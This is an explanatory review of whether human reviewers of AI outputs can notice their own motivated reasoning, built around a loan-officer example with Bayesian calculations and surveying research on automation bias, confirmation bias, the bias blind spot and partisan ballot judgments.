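# Can human overseers detect their own motivated reasoning about AI outputs?

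## What motivated reasoning is and why it is hard to tell from ordinary belief

Motivated reasoning means handling evidence in a way that favours the conclusion a person wants. Psychologists have studied it for decades in voters, patients, sports fans and students. It also matters for human oversight of artificial intelligence, because many organisations rely on a reviewer, or overseer, to catch an AI system's mistakes by accepting, rejecting or correcting its outputs. A reviewer who wants a particular answer may look for mistakes mainly in outputs that contradict it, and may do so in good faith.

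Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application for money to refit a bakery. After reading the file and meeting the applicant, she is fairly sure that he will repay. Her bonus also rises with the number of loans she approves. The bank's AI system then predicts that he will default, and she overrules it. When a colleague asks why, she points to two earlier loans that the applicant repaid on time and adds that the system often misjudges small food businesses. Both statements may be true. Nobody can tell from her decision whether she would have brought up food businesses if the system had predicted repayment, and she may not know herself.

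### Wanting an answer and being able to justify it

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account of what may be going on in the officer's head. Kunda defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and distinguished two kinds. An accuracy goal is a wish to reach the right answer, whatever it is, while a directional goal is a wish to reach a particular answer. The officer probably has both. Each goal works by changing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. An accuracy goal favours those that seem most appropriate, and a directional goal favours those most likely to yield the wanted conclusion. Researchers now usually reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal dominates.

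However, Kunda wrote that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits." They have to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. In one of the experiments she reviewed, participants who expected to play a history trivia game saw a man get a perfect score on sample questions. Those who expected him as a partner rated him better at history than those who expected him as an opponent. Yet even his future opponents rated him above average, since a perfect score was hard to dismiss. They downplayed his advantage instead by deciding that luck played a larger part in the game and that the average student was better at it.

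This makes the process hard to notice in oneself. The officer has searched her memory and found real reasons, and if she checks her reasoning, she will find them. She is missing the reasons she would have looked for if she had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda held that people do not realise that their goals have biased their search, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion on another occasion.

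Trying harder helps only partly. Kunda described experiments in which participants made fewer of several common errors if they knew, before seeing the information, that they would have to justify their judgments to others. Telling them afterwards had no effect. These participants had no preferred answer. Kunda suspected that extra effort might make matters worse for people who do have one, because more thinking would give them more arguments for it, but in 1990 nobody had seriously tested the idea. In their review of the field, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) report that incentives for accuracy can reduce motivated reasoning to some degree, and that researchers have long disagreed over whether people who reason well are less prone to it or merely better at rationalising. This is only indirect evidence about oversight, because the participants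 were judging people, policies and scientific studies, and no AI system was involved.

### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Two better-known biases can produce the same behaviour. One is confirmation bias, which Nickerson (1998) defined in *Confirmation Bias* as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to an existing belief, expectation or hypothesis. It is usually unwitting. A wish may lie behind it, but people also show it on questions in which they have no stake. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, participants tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and tested the guess only on further runs of even numbers, so they could not discover a broader rule such as "any three numbers in increasing order". An officer with no bonus at stake and no feelings about the bakery could treat the AI's prediction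 just as unfairly because she had already made up her mind.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output over one's own judgment, even when better information contradicts it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and distinguished errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. This evidence comes from people working with AI, but it mostly concerns trust, expertise and mental load, and includes little about what those people wanted.

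Automation bias is a tendency to favour whatever answer the machine gives, while motivated reasoning is a tendency to favour the answer the reviewer wants. When an output supports the conclusion the reviewer wants, both biases lead to the same quick acceptance, and an observer cannot tell them apart. When an output contradicts that conclusion, automation bias pushes the reviewer to accept it and motivated reasoning pushes them to reject it. Prior opinions complicate this further. Romeo and Conti note that confirmation bias can lead people to rely too much on systems that agree with them and too little on systems that might correct them.

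### The loan in numbers

Suppose the officer was 80% sure, before she saw the AI's output, that the applicant would repay. Suppose also that the AI is right 75% of the time, for good and bad applicants alike, and that its mistakes are unrelated to whatever made her 80% sure. The bank asks her only which outcome is more likely. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then determines how much the AI's prediction of default should lower her confidence.

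Of 100 applicants like this one, 80 will repay and 20 will default. The AI will wrongly predict default for a quarter of those who repay (20 applicants) and rightly predict it for three quarters of those who default (15 applicants). It therefore predicts default 35 times, and in 20 of those cases (57%) the applicant repays.

Repayment is still the more likely outcome. An officer who had nothing to gain and started from the same 80% would also overrule the AI, so overruling it doesn't prove motivated reasoning.

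She might instead treat the AI as only 55% reliable, little better than a coin toss, because she dislikes its answer. An AI with that reliability would predict default for 36 of the 80 good applicants and 11 of the 20 bad ones, so she would put the chance of repayment at 77% (36 out of 47). She would overrule the AI as before, but with far more confidence than the evidence allows. Her reasoning is motivated because her estimate of the AI's reliability depends on whether she likes its answer. Had it predicted repayment, she would have kept her estimate at 75% and been 92% sure that the applicant would repay.

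The same calculation is shorter in odds. She starts at 4 to 1 on repayment. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a default prediction if the applicant will repay, divided by the chance of seeing it if he will default. Here it is 25 to 75, or one third. Multiplying gives odds of 4 to 3, which is 57%. At 55% reliability the ratio is 45 to 55, and the odds hardly change. An officer can also get this ratio wrong without wanting a particular answer. Nickerson describes people who consider how probable an observation is if their hypothesis is true but never ask how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Such an officer would reason that applicants who will repay get a default prediction one time in four, so this one is not unusual, and would overlook that applicants who will default get it three times in four.

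The figure of 77% does not give her away either, because a colleague who was surer to begin with would reach it honestly:

| Officer | Belief in repayment before | Reliability granted to the AI | Belief in repayment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 80%, takes the AI at its record | 80% | 75% | 57% |
| Starts at 80%, marks the AI down because the answer is unwelcome | 80% | 55% | 77% |
| Starts at 91%, takes the AI at its record | 91% | 75% | 77% |

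The officer can even lower her estimate of the AI's reliability without motivated reasoning. If she does not know how good the AI is, a prediction that contradicts something she has good grounds to believe is some evidence that the AI is poor. If she starts out thinking that 75% and 55% accuracy are equally likely, the default prediction should lower her probability of the 75% figure only from 50% to about 43%. If the 75% comes from a long record of past loans, one surprising answer gives her almost no reason to revise it. Researchers can rule out this explanation in a laboratory by giving people messages from which an unbiased reasoner would learn nothing about the source, as Thaler (2020) did in *The Fake News Effect*.

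### What researchers still dispute

The ambiguity in the loan case has been a problem throughout research on motivated reasoning. In the 1970s critics argued that prior beliefs alone could explain every supposed demonstration of it, and Kunda agreed that this was true of many of the studies she reviewed. For instance, smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking, but they may have thought smoking was less dangerous before they heard of the report.

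She tried to do better in a study of her own, in which participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risks as mild. Men presumably hold the same beliefs about caffeine as women do, so the doubt seems to have come from having something to lose. This is good evidence, but it depends on that assumption about men's beliefs. The trivia experiment is cleaner because the experimenters assigned partners and opponents at random, so prior beliefs could not explain the gap between the groups. An officer looking at a single loan has no such groups to compare.

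Hutmacher and colleagues call this the observational equivalence problem. People's wishes and beliefs usually coincide, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. They think it plausible that both play a part in most biased judgments. In their view, asking people separately what they want and what they believe helps, but it may not settle the matter because wishes and beliefs can produce each other. The officer's 80% may have the same problem. If the bonus helped her to remember the applicants who repaid and forget those who did not, she could apply Bayes' rule correctly to what she remembered and still be reasoning towards her bonus.

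Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about when such a bias is irrational. Some hold that a person with well-founded views should expect contrary arguments to contain more flaws, and may fairly inspect them harder. Others hold that people should judge evidence on its merits, whether or not it suits them. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that experiments cannot decide between these standards. The loan case is easier than most because the AI has a known record. The 80% already accounts for the officer's prior belief, so she counts that belief twice if she also uses it to mark down the reliability the bank has measured.

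The remaining disputes affect what a reviewer should watch for. Kunda held that any preference could cause motivated reasoning, including a wish to earn money or save effort. Other researchers suspect that a preference has this effect only when it involves a person's identity. If so, the officer's pride in her judgment of character might matter more than her bonus. Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Some think people examine unwelcome information longer and harder and accept the rest with little thought. Others think people judge welcome and unwelcome information by different rules, perhaps spending just as long on each. An officer who compared the time she spent on welcome and unwelcome outputs might notice the first pattern but would miss the second.

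Hutmacher and colleagues still think motivated reasoning exists. Researchers have found the basic effect repeatedly, across many topics and methods, but they lack a sharp definition of it. Most theories are stated only in words. Rigoli (2026) tries to fill this gap in *Bayes or Pascal?* with a computational model built on Bayesian accounts of belief.

### What a reviewer would have to notice

A reviewer who hopes to catch her own motivated reasoning depends on metacognitive monitoring, which means judging the quality of one's thinking during or just after it. Psychologists usually measure it by asking for a confidence rating after each answer and checking how well the ratings track accuracy. Double (2025) ran such tests with dot-counting and pattern puzzles in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, and people who described themselves as better monitors tended to do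 worse on many of the measures. The participants had no stake in the answers. The tests also measure whether people know when they are right, not whether they know why they reached an answer.

For the loan officer, noticing motivated reasoning could mean noticing that she has a preference, that the preference affected this decision, or how large the effect was.

The preference is the easiest to find. Her bonus is in her contract, and if she thinks about it she will probably admit that she liked the applicant. But this is only weak evidence that her reasoning was motivated, because an officer with the same bonus who arrived at 57% honestly would have made the same decision.

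To know that the preference affected the decision, she would have to observe a cause at work in her own mind. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people mostly cannot do this. When asked why they did something, people rely on their ideas about what would plausibly cause such behaviour, and they are right when those ideas happen to fit. The officer would be asking whether a bonus would sway someone like her, and most people judge themselves generously on that question. She may also not remember her original view. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people who had written an essay against their own opinion shifted towards the essay's position, then reported that they had held the new opinion all along. Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002), in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, give the example of a law partner who argues against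 hiring a young Black attorney whom she found arrogant. The partner later wonders whether his race affected her impression, but she cannot find out by thinking about it.

The size of the effect matters because it determines whether the decision was wrong. If the bank wants only the likelier outcome, moving from 57% to 77% doesn't change the decision. If the bank lends only above 70%, the same shift turns a refusal into an approval. People who know that something has biased them are poor at judging how much to correct for it. In a 1994 survey quoted by Econlib (2010), Wilson and Brekke found that awareness removed the bias in some studies, while in others people corrected too little, corrected too much or did not adjust at all. In some, experimenters made participants think of kindness, which normally makes people rate a stranger as kinder; participants who realised this rated the stranger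 as less kind than they otherwise would have. These experiments are old and none involved a wish for a particular answer, but the loan officer could make the same mistake. If she suspects herself and cuts her 77% to 45%, she will turn down an applicant who would probably have repaid. To find the correct figure of 57%, she would need to know how far she would have trusted the AI if its answer had been welcome.

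## How reviewers treat AI outputs that match what they already believe or want

The loan officer cannot find out how far she would have trusted the AI if it had predicted repayment. Experimenters can come closer by showing some people an output that suits them and similar people one that does not, then comparing how often each group accepts the output. Several teams have done this, or something similar, with people who were reviewing AI advice or believed they were. Their results are direct evidence about oversight, but they provide less evidence about motivated reasoning, because nearly all the teams studied whether an output fitted something the reviewer already believed rather than something the reviewer wanted. Only one team gave reviewers an incentive to prefer a particular answer, which was that it saved them a little effort.

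### Advice that fits a stereotype

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played school board members who had to let go one of three teachers on trial contracts. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told a random subset of participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The two kinds of evidence always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment.

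Participants showed no clear sign of deferring to machines, which would have led more of them to follow the score when they thought it came from an algorithm. In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score was attributed to an algorithm, and 11.9% when it was attributed to consultants. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Most participants sided with the written assessment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that automation bias may be more common among pilots and doctors because they have worked for years with machines that are usually right, and that officials could become more deferential as they gain similar experience.

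The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, following algorithmic advice more when it fits one's existing views or stereotypes. For some participants, the researchers changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname from a typically Dutch one to El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6% when it counted against the Dutch one.

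This result is weaker than it looks. If the name made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 4% of the time, and in either direction about 8% of the time. When the researchers excluded people who had misread the task, the gap shrank to 9.5% against 7% and was no longer statistically significant. The gap in the full sample also came mostly from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought they were following an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% (22 of 189) and 10.6% (23 of 216). The researchers could not show that the bias differed between the two sources, so they treated it as common to both, but the study provides very little evidence about AI outputs in particular.

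The researchers also did not measure what participants thought of Moroccan-Dutch teachers. They assumed that people of Dutch descent were more likely to hold a negative stereotype. A participant would make the same decision whether he followed the score because he expected such a teacher to be worse at the job (a prior belief) or because he did not want one on the staff (a motive).

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study by Stevenson of criminal cases in Kentucky, where risk scores became a mandatory part of pretrial procedure in 2011. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. They were making real decisions, with far more at stake than people filling in a survey, but the defendants may also have differed in ways that the judges saw and that are missing from the court records.

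The third Dutch experiment, which repeated the task with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, found the opposite. Of the 1,203 who were of Dutch descent, 5.0% followed the low score for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3% followed it for the Dutch one. The civil servants were also less willing to follow a score from an algorithm (4.8%) than one from consultants (8.6%). A month before the experiment, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that counted nationality as a risk factor when selecting benefit claims for closer checks, and officials had wrongly accused many families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud.

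Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, noting that a third of the participants brought it up unprompted when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms showed no significant distrust of the algorithm's scores. This finding helps to explain why civil servants trusted the algorithm less than the consultants, but not how they treated the Moroccan-Dutch teacher.

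The researchers could not confirm the explanation because they had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal. Participants in the third experiment also had different occupations from those in the second, were older on average and included fewer women. They answered through a panel linked to the government, and may have wanted to appear unprejudiced even though the researchers had promised anonymity. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this possibility plausible, though less so than their own explanation.

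If they are right, people who know about a bias can change how they treat an AI's advice, which would be good news for overseers. But the civil servants were more lenient towards the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than towards a Dutch teacher with the same file, which looks like the overcorrection that Wilson and Brekke described.

### Advice that fits a first opinion

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave written cases to mental health professionals and to psychology students who knew how to assess patients and decide what care they needed. After participants made an initial diagnosis, a mock AI system gave a recommendation. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match.

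This shows that clinicians like agreement, but not that they like it too much. Like the loan officer who was 80% sure, a clinician with good grounds for a diagnosis should not abandon it easily. Guidance from Health Education England, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, warns clinicians against "rejection bias", which it describes as rejecting AI recommendations "without due consideration" when they contradict clinical intuition, but acceptance rates don't show how much consideration people gave the advice.

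In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used a task with known right answers. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with a prediction from a real AI model. The researchers then took the cases in which the expert was wrong both times and modelled the final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. When the two were within 15 percentage points of each other, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's first estimate 0.25. When they were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47.

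The experts therefore seem to have relied on the AI most when it repeated their own mistake. However, the researchers selected the two sets of cases differently. They kept a case with a close prediction only if the first estimate, the prediction and the final estimate all missed the truth in the same direction. An expert who distrusted a close prediction and overshot to the other side of the truth would have dropped out of the analysis, while one who did so with a distant prediction would have stayed in. It is also harder to tell how much weight an expert gave the first estimate and the prediction when the two are nearly the same.

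A simpler measure gives a smaller difference. On average, the experts moved 55% of the way towards a prediction close to their own estimate and 49% of the way towards a distant one. An expert who first said 40% would move to about 45% or 46% if the AI predicted 50%, and to about 55% if it predicted 70%. The experts mildly preferred agreement but still took distant predictions into account.

The experts' confidence differed more. They rated it at 3.87 out of 5 when the AI's prediction was close to their first estimate and at 3.24 when it was not. Some of this gap may come from the images, since a hard image would lower confidence and also make the expert and the AI more likely to disagree. It is also reasonable to feel more confident when a second opinion agrees, provided the two opinions do not share the same errors. In this study they did, and the experts had no way of knowing it.

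Rosenbacke (2025) uses the term "false confirmation" for errors in which a clinician is wrong and the AI wrongly agrees. In a "true conflict" error, the clinician is wrong and ignores good advice, and in a "false conflict" error, a correct clinician gives in to bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues report that when Rosenbacke asked doctors to assess the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help, almost none of them revised a wrong judgment that the AI had confirmed. False confirmations made up two thirds of all the errors in that study. They are also the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch by watching her own reactions, because without a disagreement to show that someone has made a mistake, she has no reason to look again.

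Experts do sometimes defer to AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of the same design, again with 28 pathology experts, in which the AI improved overall performance. But bad advice also led experts to abandon a correct first estimate, at a rate of about 7%. Experts who had more experience, or who had been more confident working alone, relied on the AI less. In the 2024 analysis, a ten-second countdown made experts rely on the AI more and made it matter less whether the AI agreed with them. A hurried reviewer may therefore show more automation bias and less confirmation bias.

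Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025), in *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, had 140 lay people decide whether ten applicants deserved credit, and another 140 predict whether ten offenders would commit another crime. Participants answered, saw an AI's recommendation and then answered again. One version of the AI accepted 60% of the men and 20% of the women, while the other accepted 40% of each. Participants overrode the AI less often when its acceptance rates for men and women were closer to the rates in their own first answers. In the crime task, those who thought the AI was fair also overrode it less. The researchers conclude that reviewers may turn an even-handed AI's recommendations back into biased decisions.

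Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Five of the ten applicants were women, and the biased AI accepted one of them. A participant who first accepted all five women must have disagreed with the AI at least four times before seeing its recommendations. If the participant then ignored the AI completely, those disagreements would count as overrides, producing both a low match with the AI and a high number of overrides. So the finding does not by itself show that a shared bias made anyone more willing to be persuaded.

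People who work with a chatbot can also influence which answer they get. A loan officer who asks why a bakery might be a safe borrower will get reasons for lending to bakeries. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that such narrow searches kept people from revising their beliefs, both on Google and with ChatGPT. Prompting people to account for how narrow their own search was helped only a little. Changing the search engine or chatbot to give broader answers worked better.

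*Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) examines how people reason about a question while using generative AI. In the preliminary results, participants continued to favour what they already believed, even though the AI was better than the human groups at identifying credible information. Neither working with the AI nor receiving guidance on how to prompt it made a significant difference. The project is still in progress, and either may have had an effect too small for the study to detect.

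### Attitudes to AI in general

A reviewer may also have opinions about AI itself, regardless of what it recommends. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. Each worker checked ten suggestions, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

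About a week before the task, 1,230 of these workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers do not know the attitudes of the workers outside this group, whose results resembled those of the less sceptical half.

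The sceptics also rejected more correct figures. This suggests that they needed less evidence of a fault before flagging an output (a lower criterion), and were not only better at spotting errors. A lower criterion can improve accuracy when most outputs are wrong, as they were here. Suppose, to use invented rates, that a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 30% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 65% and wrongly flags 20%. If four in seven figures are wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic is right 73% of the time and the enthusiast 71%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic is right about 71% of the time and the enthusiast about 79%. An organisation that chose sceptical reviewers because of this study would catch more errors, but it might also reject more good outputs.

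A general attitude to AI also differs from motivated reasoning about a particular output. A worker who distrusts AI has no reason to care whether a company emitted 533 tonnes or 869. Her scepticism makes her harder on every suggestion, whereas the loan officer is harder on predictions of default than on predictions of repayment. A reviewer could learn that she generally trusts AI too much and still not know whether she is more lenient with outputs that match what she believes or wants.

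### Reviewers with something to gain

Beck and colleagues offered some workers a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10% of that group, but this had no meaningful effect on performance. The bonus may have been too small, or the task may have been too hard, since workers caught 82% of the planted typing errors but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. In Kunda's terms, this bonus gave workers an accuracy goal, whereas the loan officer's bonus gives her a directional one.

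Another part of the same experiment came closer to her position. Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, which made "correct" the convenient answer. They marked fewer suggestions as wrong, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms than workers who only had to click, although their overall accuracy was about the same (68% against 66%). The researchers randomly assigned this requirement, so prior beliefs cannot explain the difference.

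A wish to save effort can be a motive in Kunda's sense. But a worker who clicked "correct" may have seen that the figure was wrong and knowingly cut corners to get the job done. Another may have looked less hard for an error because he did not want to find one, and honestly believed that the figure was right. The experiment recorded only what people clicked, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. The experimenters also did not ask workers whether they thought the extra typing had affected their answers.

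Outside the laboratory, some reviewers have a professional stake in the success of the AI systems they review. Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that AI researchers, who tend to think well of AI, may overlook errors when they evaluate such systems themselves.

In one documented case, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to settle the question. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It concluded that the model could not easily do these jobs and that the resulting risk was very low. METR also noted that one respondent had never directly answered the question about the threshold,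 and expected the company to revise its report to make this clear.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who said that only 11 of the 16 had initially given a strong signal. He warned that this arrangement risked groupthink and professional and social pressure. These are good reasons to want an outside opinion, but they are not evidence that anyone's judgment was biased. The respondents worked for the company whose model they were judging, but it is not obvious which answer they would have preferred. An engineer might want the model to fall below a safety threshold so that it can be released, or might want it to exceed the threshold out of pride in having helped build a model that can do a colleague's job.

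Developers have also reached conclusions that were inconvenient for them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. To show that a company's interest in one answer had influenced a staff survey, an investigator would need to know how the company treated answers on each side of the threshold, for example whether it followed up with respondents who thought the model might be capable enough but accepted reassuring answers without further questions.

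## Asking yourself whether you are biased

The simplest way to check a reviewer's motives is to ask her about them. A bank's review form could ask officers whether their bonus, or their liking for the applicant, affected the decision. The answers would help only if officers who were swayed said so more often than officers who were not. Psychologists have tested whether people can recognize such influences, usually by giving them a task that produces a bias and then asking how much the bias affected them. These studies are the most direct evidence available on whether people can detect their own motivated reasoning, though they bear only indirectly on AI oversight because none of the tasks involved an AI system.

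### The bias blind spot

The best-known result comes from the psychologists Pronin, Lin and Ross, who in 2002 described eight biases to participants, such as taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances, and asked how strongly each one applied to them and to the average American. People tended to rate themselves as less biased than others, a pattern now called the bias blind spot. The studies were small, with 24 to 91 people in each. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the test with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, and registered their plans before collecting the data. The gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others was 1.00 standard deviations, compared with 0.86 in the original. In the largest sample, 621 Americans rated themselves 4.7 on average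 on a nine-point scale and rated other people 6.5.

Learning about a bias did little to make people see it in themselves. The same 621 Americans rated their own personalities, mostly as better than average, and then read that people commonly overrate themselves. Only 18% accepted that an objective measure would be less favorable than their own ratings.

The blind spot is easy to overstate, though. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), one of the biases participants rated was very close to motivated reasoning: being more critical of evidence that an activity is dangerous if one does it oneself. Most participants acknowledged this tendency in themselves, but on average they rated themselves slightly less prone to it than the average respondent (4.5 versus 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7).

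These ratings also concern people's habits in general. A loan officer may be right that she is less biased than most of her colleagues and still have been swayed on the bakery loan. If nearly everyone claims to be less biased than average, many must be wrong, but they may be overestimating other people's bias and judging their own correctly.

Professionals show the same pattern. Mandel and colleagues cite surveys in which forensic experts saw bias as much less of a problem for themselves than for other experts. Chandrashekar and colleagues describe research on a case similar to the loan officer's bonus, in which doctors thought that gifts from drug companies strongly affected their peers' judgment but not their own. The review *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* also reports this blind spot in investing, human resources and law.

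### Why people find no bias when they look

Pronin and her colleagues argued that the blind spot arises because people judge others' bias by their behavior, but look for their own by searching their thoughts. The loan officer would find only her reasons about small food businesses and conclude that she had been fair. In 2007, Pronin and Kugler asked participants how they had arrived at their ratings. Participants said they relied more on looking for thoughts and motives when rating themselves, and more on how people generally behave when rating others.

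Mandel and colleagues repeated this test with 404 people and found much weaker support. Participants said they relied mainly on general behaviour when rating both themselves and others, though by a smaller margin for themselves. People who leaned more on introspection for themselves than for others did have larger blind spots, but the correlation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. Neither study is a strong test, because both depend on people reporting correctly how they made a judgment, and Nisbett and Wilson's work gives reason to doubt that they can.

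Mandel and colleagues also examined whether people who claim to be less biased are right. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test had somewhat larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20). However, when the researchers used tasks to measure six of the biases directly, people with larger blind spots tended to be less biased on only one, the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others. A clever reviewer's confidence in her own impartiality is therefore poor evidence that she is impartial.

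Mandel and colleagues favour the explanation that the questionnaire itself produces much of the blind spot. Participants read that psychologists have found a bias in people generally, and then have to say whether the average person has it, so the natural answer is to repeat what they have just read. They learn nothing definite about themselves from the description, so their self-ratings should vary more and be high less often. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of the 653 participants gave other people an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, and 50% gave themselves one.

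But the second of these results mostly restates the blind spot. An obvious alternative explanation for the first is that people know more about themselves than about an average stranger. A better test would change the description and see whether the gap shrank, but Mandel and colleagues did not do this. They point out that participants in one of the original 2002 studies rated themselves no less biased than one of their parents on nearly every item. That fits their account, though people may also think well of their parents. If Mandel and colleagues are right, training that shrinks people's blind spot might change their questionnaire answers without changing how they judge evidence.

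### Good news and bad news

To find out whether people notice a bias, researchers have to compare what people report with what they did. *Self-Awareness Processes in Motivated Reasoning* (McKenna, 2024) describes six studies that did this. In the first, 159 students estimated the chance that each of 67 events would happen to them, such as attending a party in the next month. They then saw how common the event was among people like them and could revise their estimate. If a student estimated 20% and learned that the figure for her peers was 51%, that would be good news if she liked parties and bad news if she dreaded them.

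The students revised their estimates by an average of 6.8 percentage points after good news and 3.9 after bad news. After each revision, they rated from 1 to 5 how much it had mattered to them whether the figure was optimistic or pessimistic. If they could tell that their wishes were affecting them, they should have reported more influence after large revisions towards good news and after small revisions in response to bad news. Instead, they reported more influence after larger revisions, whether the news was good or bad. They seem to have judged how biased they were by how much they had changed their minds, so a student who ignored bad news would think she was unbiased.

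McKenna then asked 378 Democrats and Republicans to forecast 14 races in the 2022 US midterm elections. After each forecast, participants saw a prediction from the website FiveThirtyEight and could revise their own. They moved their forecasts 11.5 points after good news for their party and 9.9 points after bad news. This time, how much they said politics had influenced them had no clear relation to how far they moved, for either kind of news.

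Observers seemed to detect bias better than participants did in themselves. McKenna showed each of 281 new people one earlier participant's political party, forecasts and revisions. The observers reported more political influence when the participant had moved a long way towards good news or had barely moved towards bad news, a pattern the self-reports didn't show. Their average rating was also slightly higher than the average self-rating, at 2.8 against 2.6.

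The peers' judgments may not have been accurate. Their question included a sentence, which the original participants never saw, pointing out that politics might have influenced someone who moved very little. This hinted at the pattern the peers then reported. The peers also couldn't see anyone's reasoning, and may have relied on a general belief about how partisans behave. That belief is correct on average but can be unfair to individuals. For example, a Republican who accepts FiveThirtyEight's forecast whether it is good or bad for her party is not biased, but a peer relying on this belief would judge her biased whenever the forecast was good for her party.

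The study therefore gives stronger evidence that people failed to report the bias than that others could detect it in a particular person. It also shows why this type of bias is hard to notice. No single revision was unreasonable, and the bias was a difference of two or three points between groups of answers that participants gave one at a time, in mixed order. The loan officer has the same difficulty if she trusts the AI slightly less on days when she dislikes its answer.

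### Throwing out the other side's ballots

McKenna's next experiment used a simpler decision. 384 Democrats and Republicans chose whether to keep or discard each of 40 hand-marked ballots, half for Donald Trump and half for Joe Biden. Half the ballots were ambiguous, with smudges or stray marks, and the rest were clearly valid or clearly spoiled. After each decision, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether favouring a candidate had influenced them.

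Participants discarded 34% of the ambiguous ballots for the other party and 23% of those for their own. They also discarded 10% of the other party's plainly valid ballots and 3% of their own party's. Yet they gave the lowest possible rating, meaning no influence, on 82.8% of all ballots.

The 82.8% figure does not show that people admitted to bias too rarely, because a person who reports no influence is right if her party preference made no difference, and usually it made none. Over the whole task, the average participant discarded about 1.6 more ballots from the other party than from her own, so on balance party preference changed about 4% of the 40 decisions. The true share is probably higher, because people who leaned against their own party cancel out some of those who favoured it. Participants admitted to some influence on 17% of decisions.

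McKenna also looked at the ballots on which participants said their preference had no influence. On these, Republicans discarded 45% of the other party's ballots and 41% of their own party's, while Democrats discarded 39% of each. Across all ballots, the gap was 13 points for Republicans and 3 for Democrats. Some of the Republicans' denials must have been wrong, but much of the bias came from decisions in which people admitted that their preference played a part.

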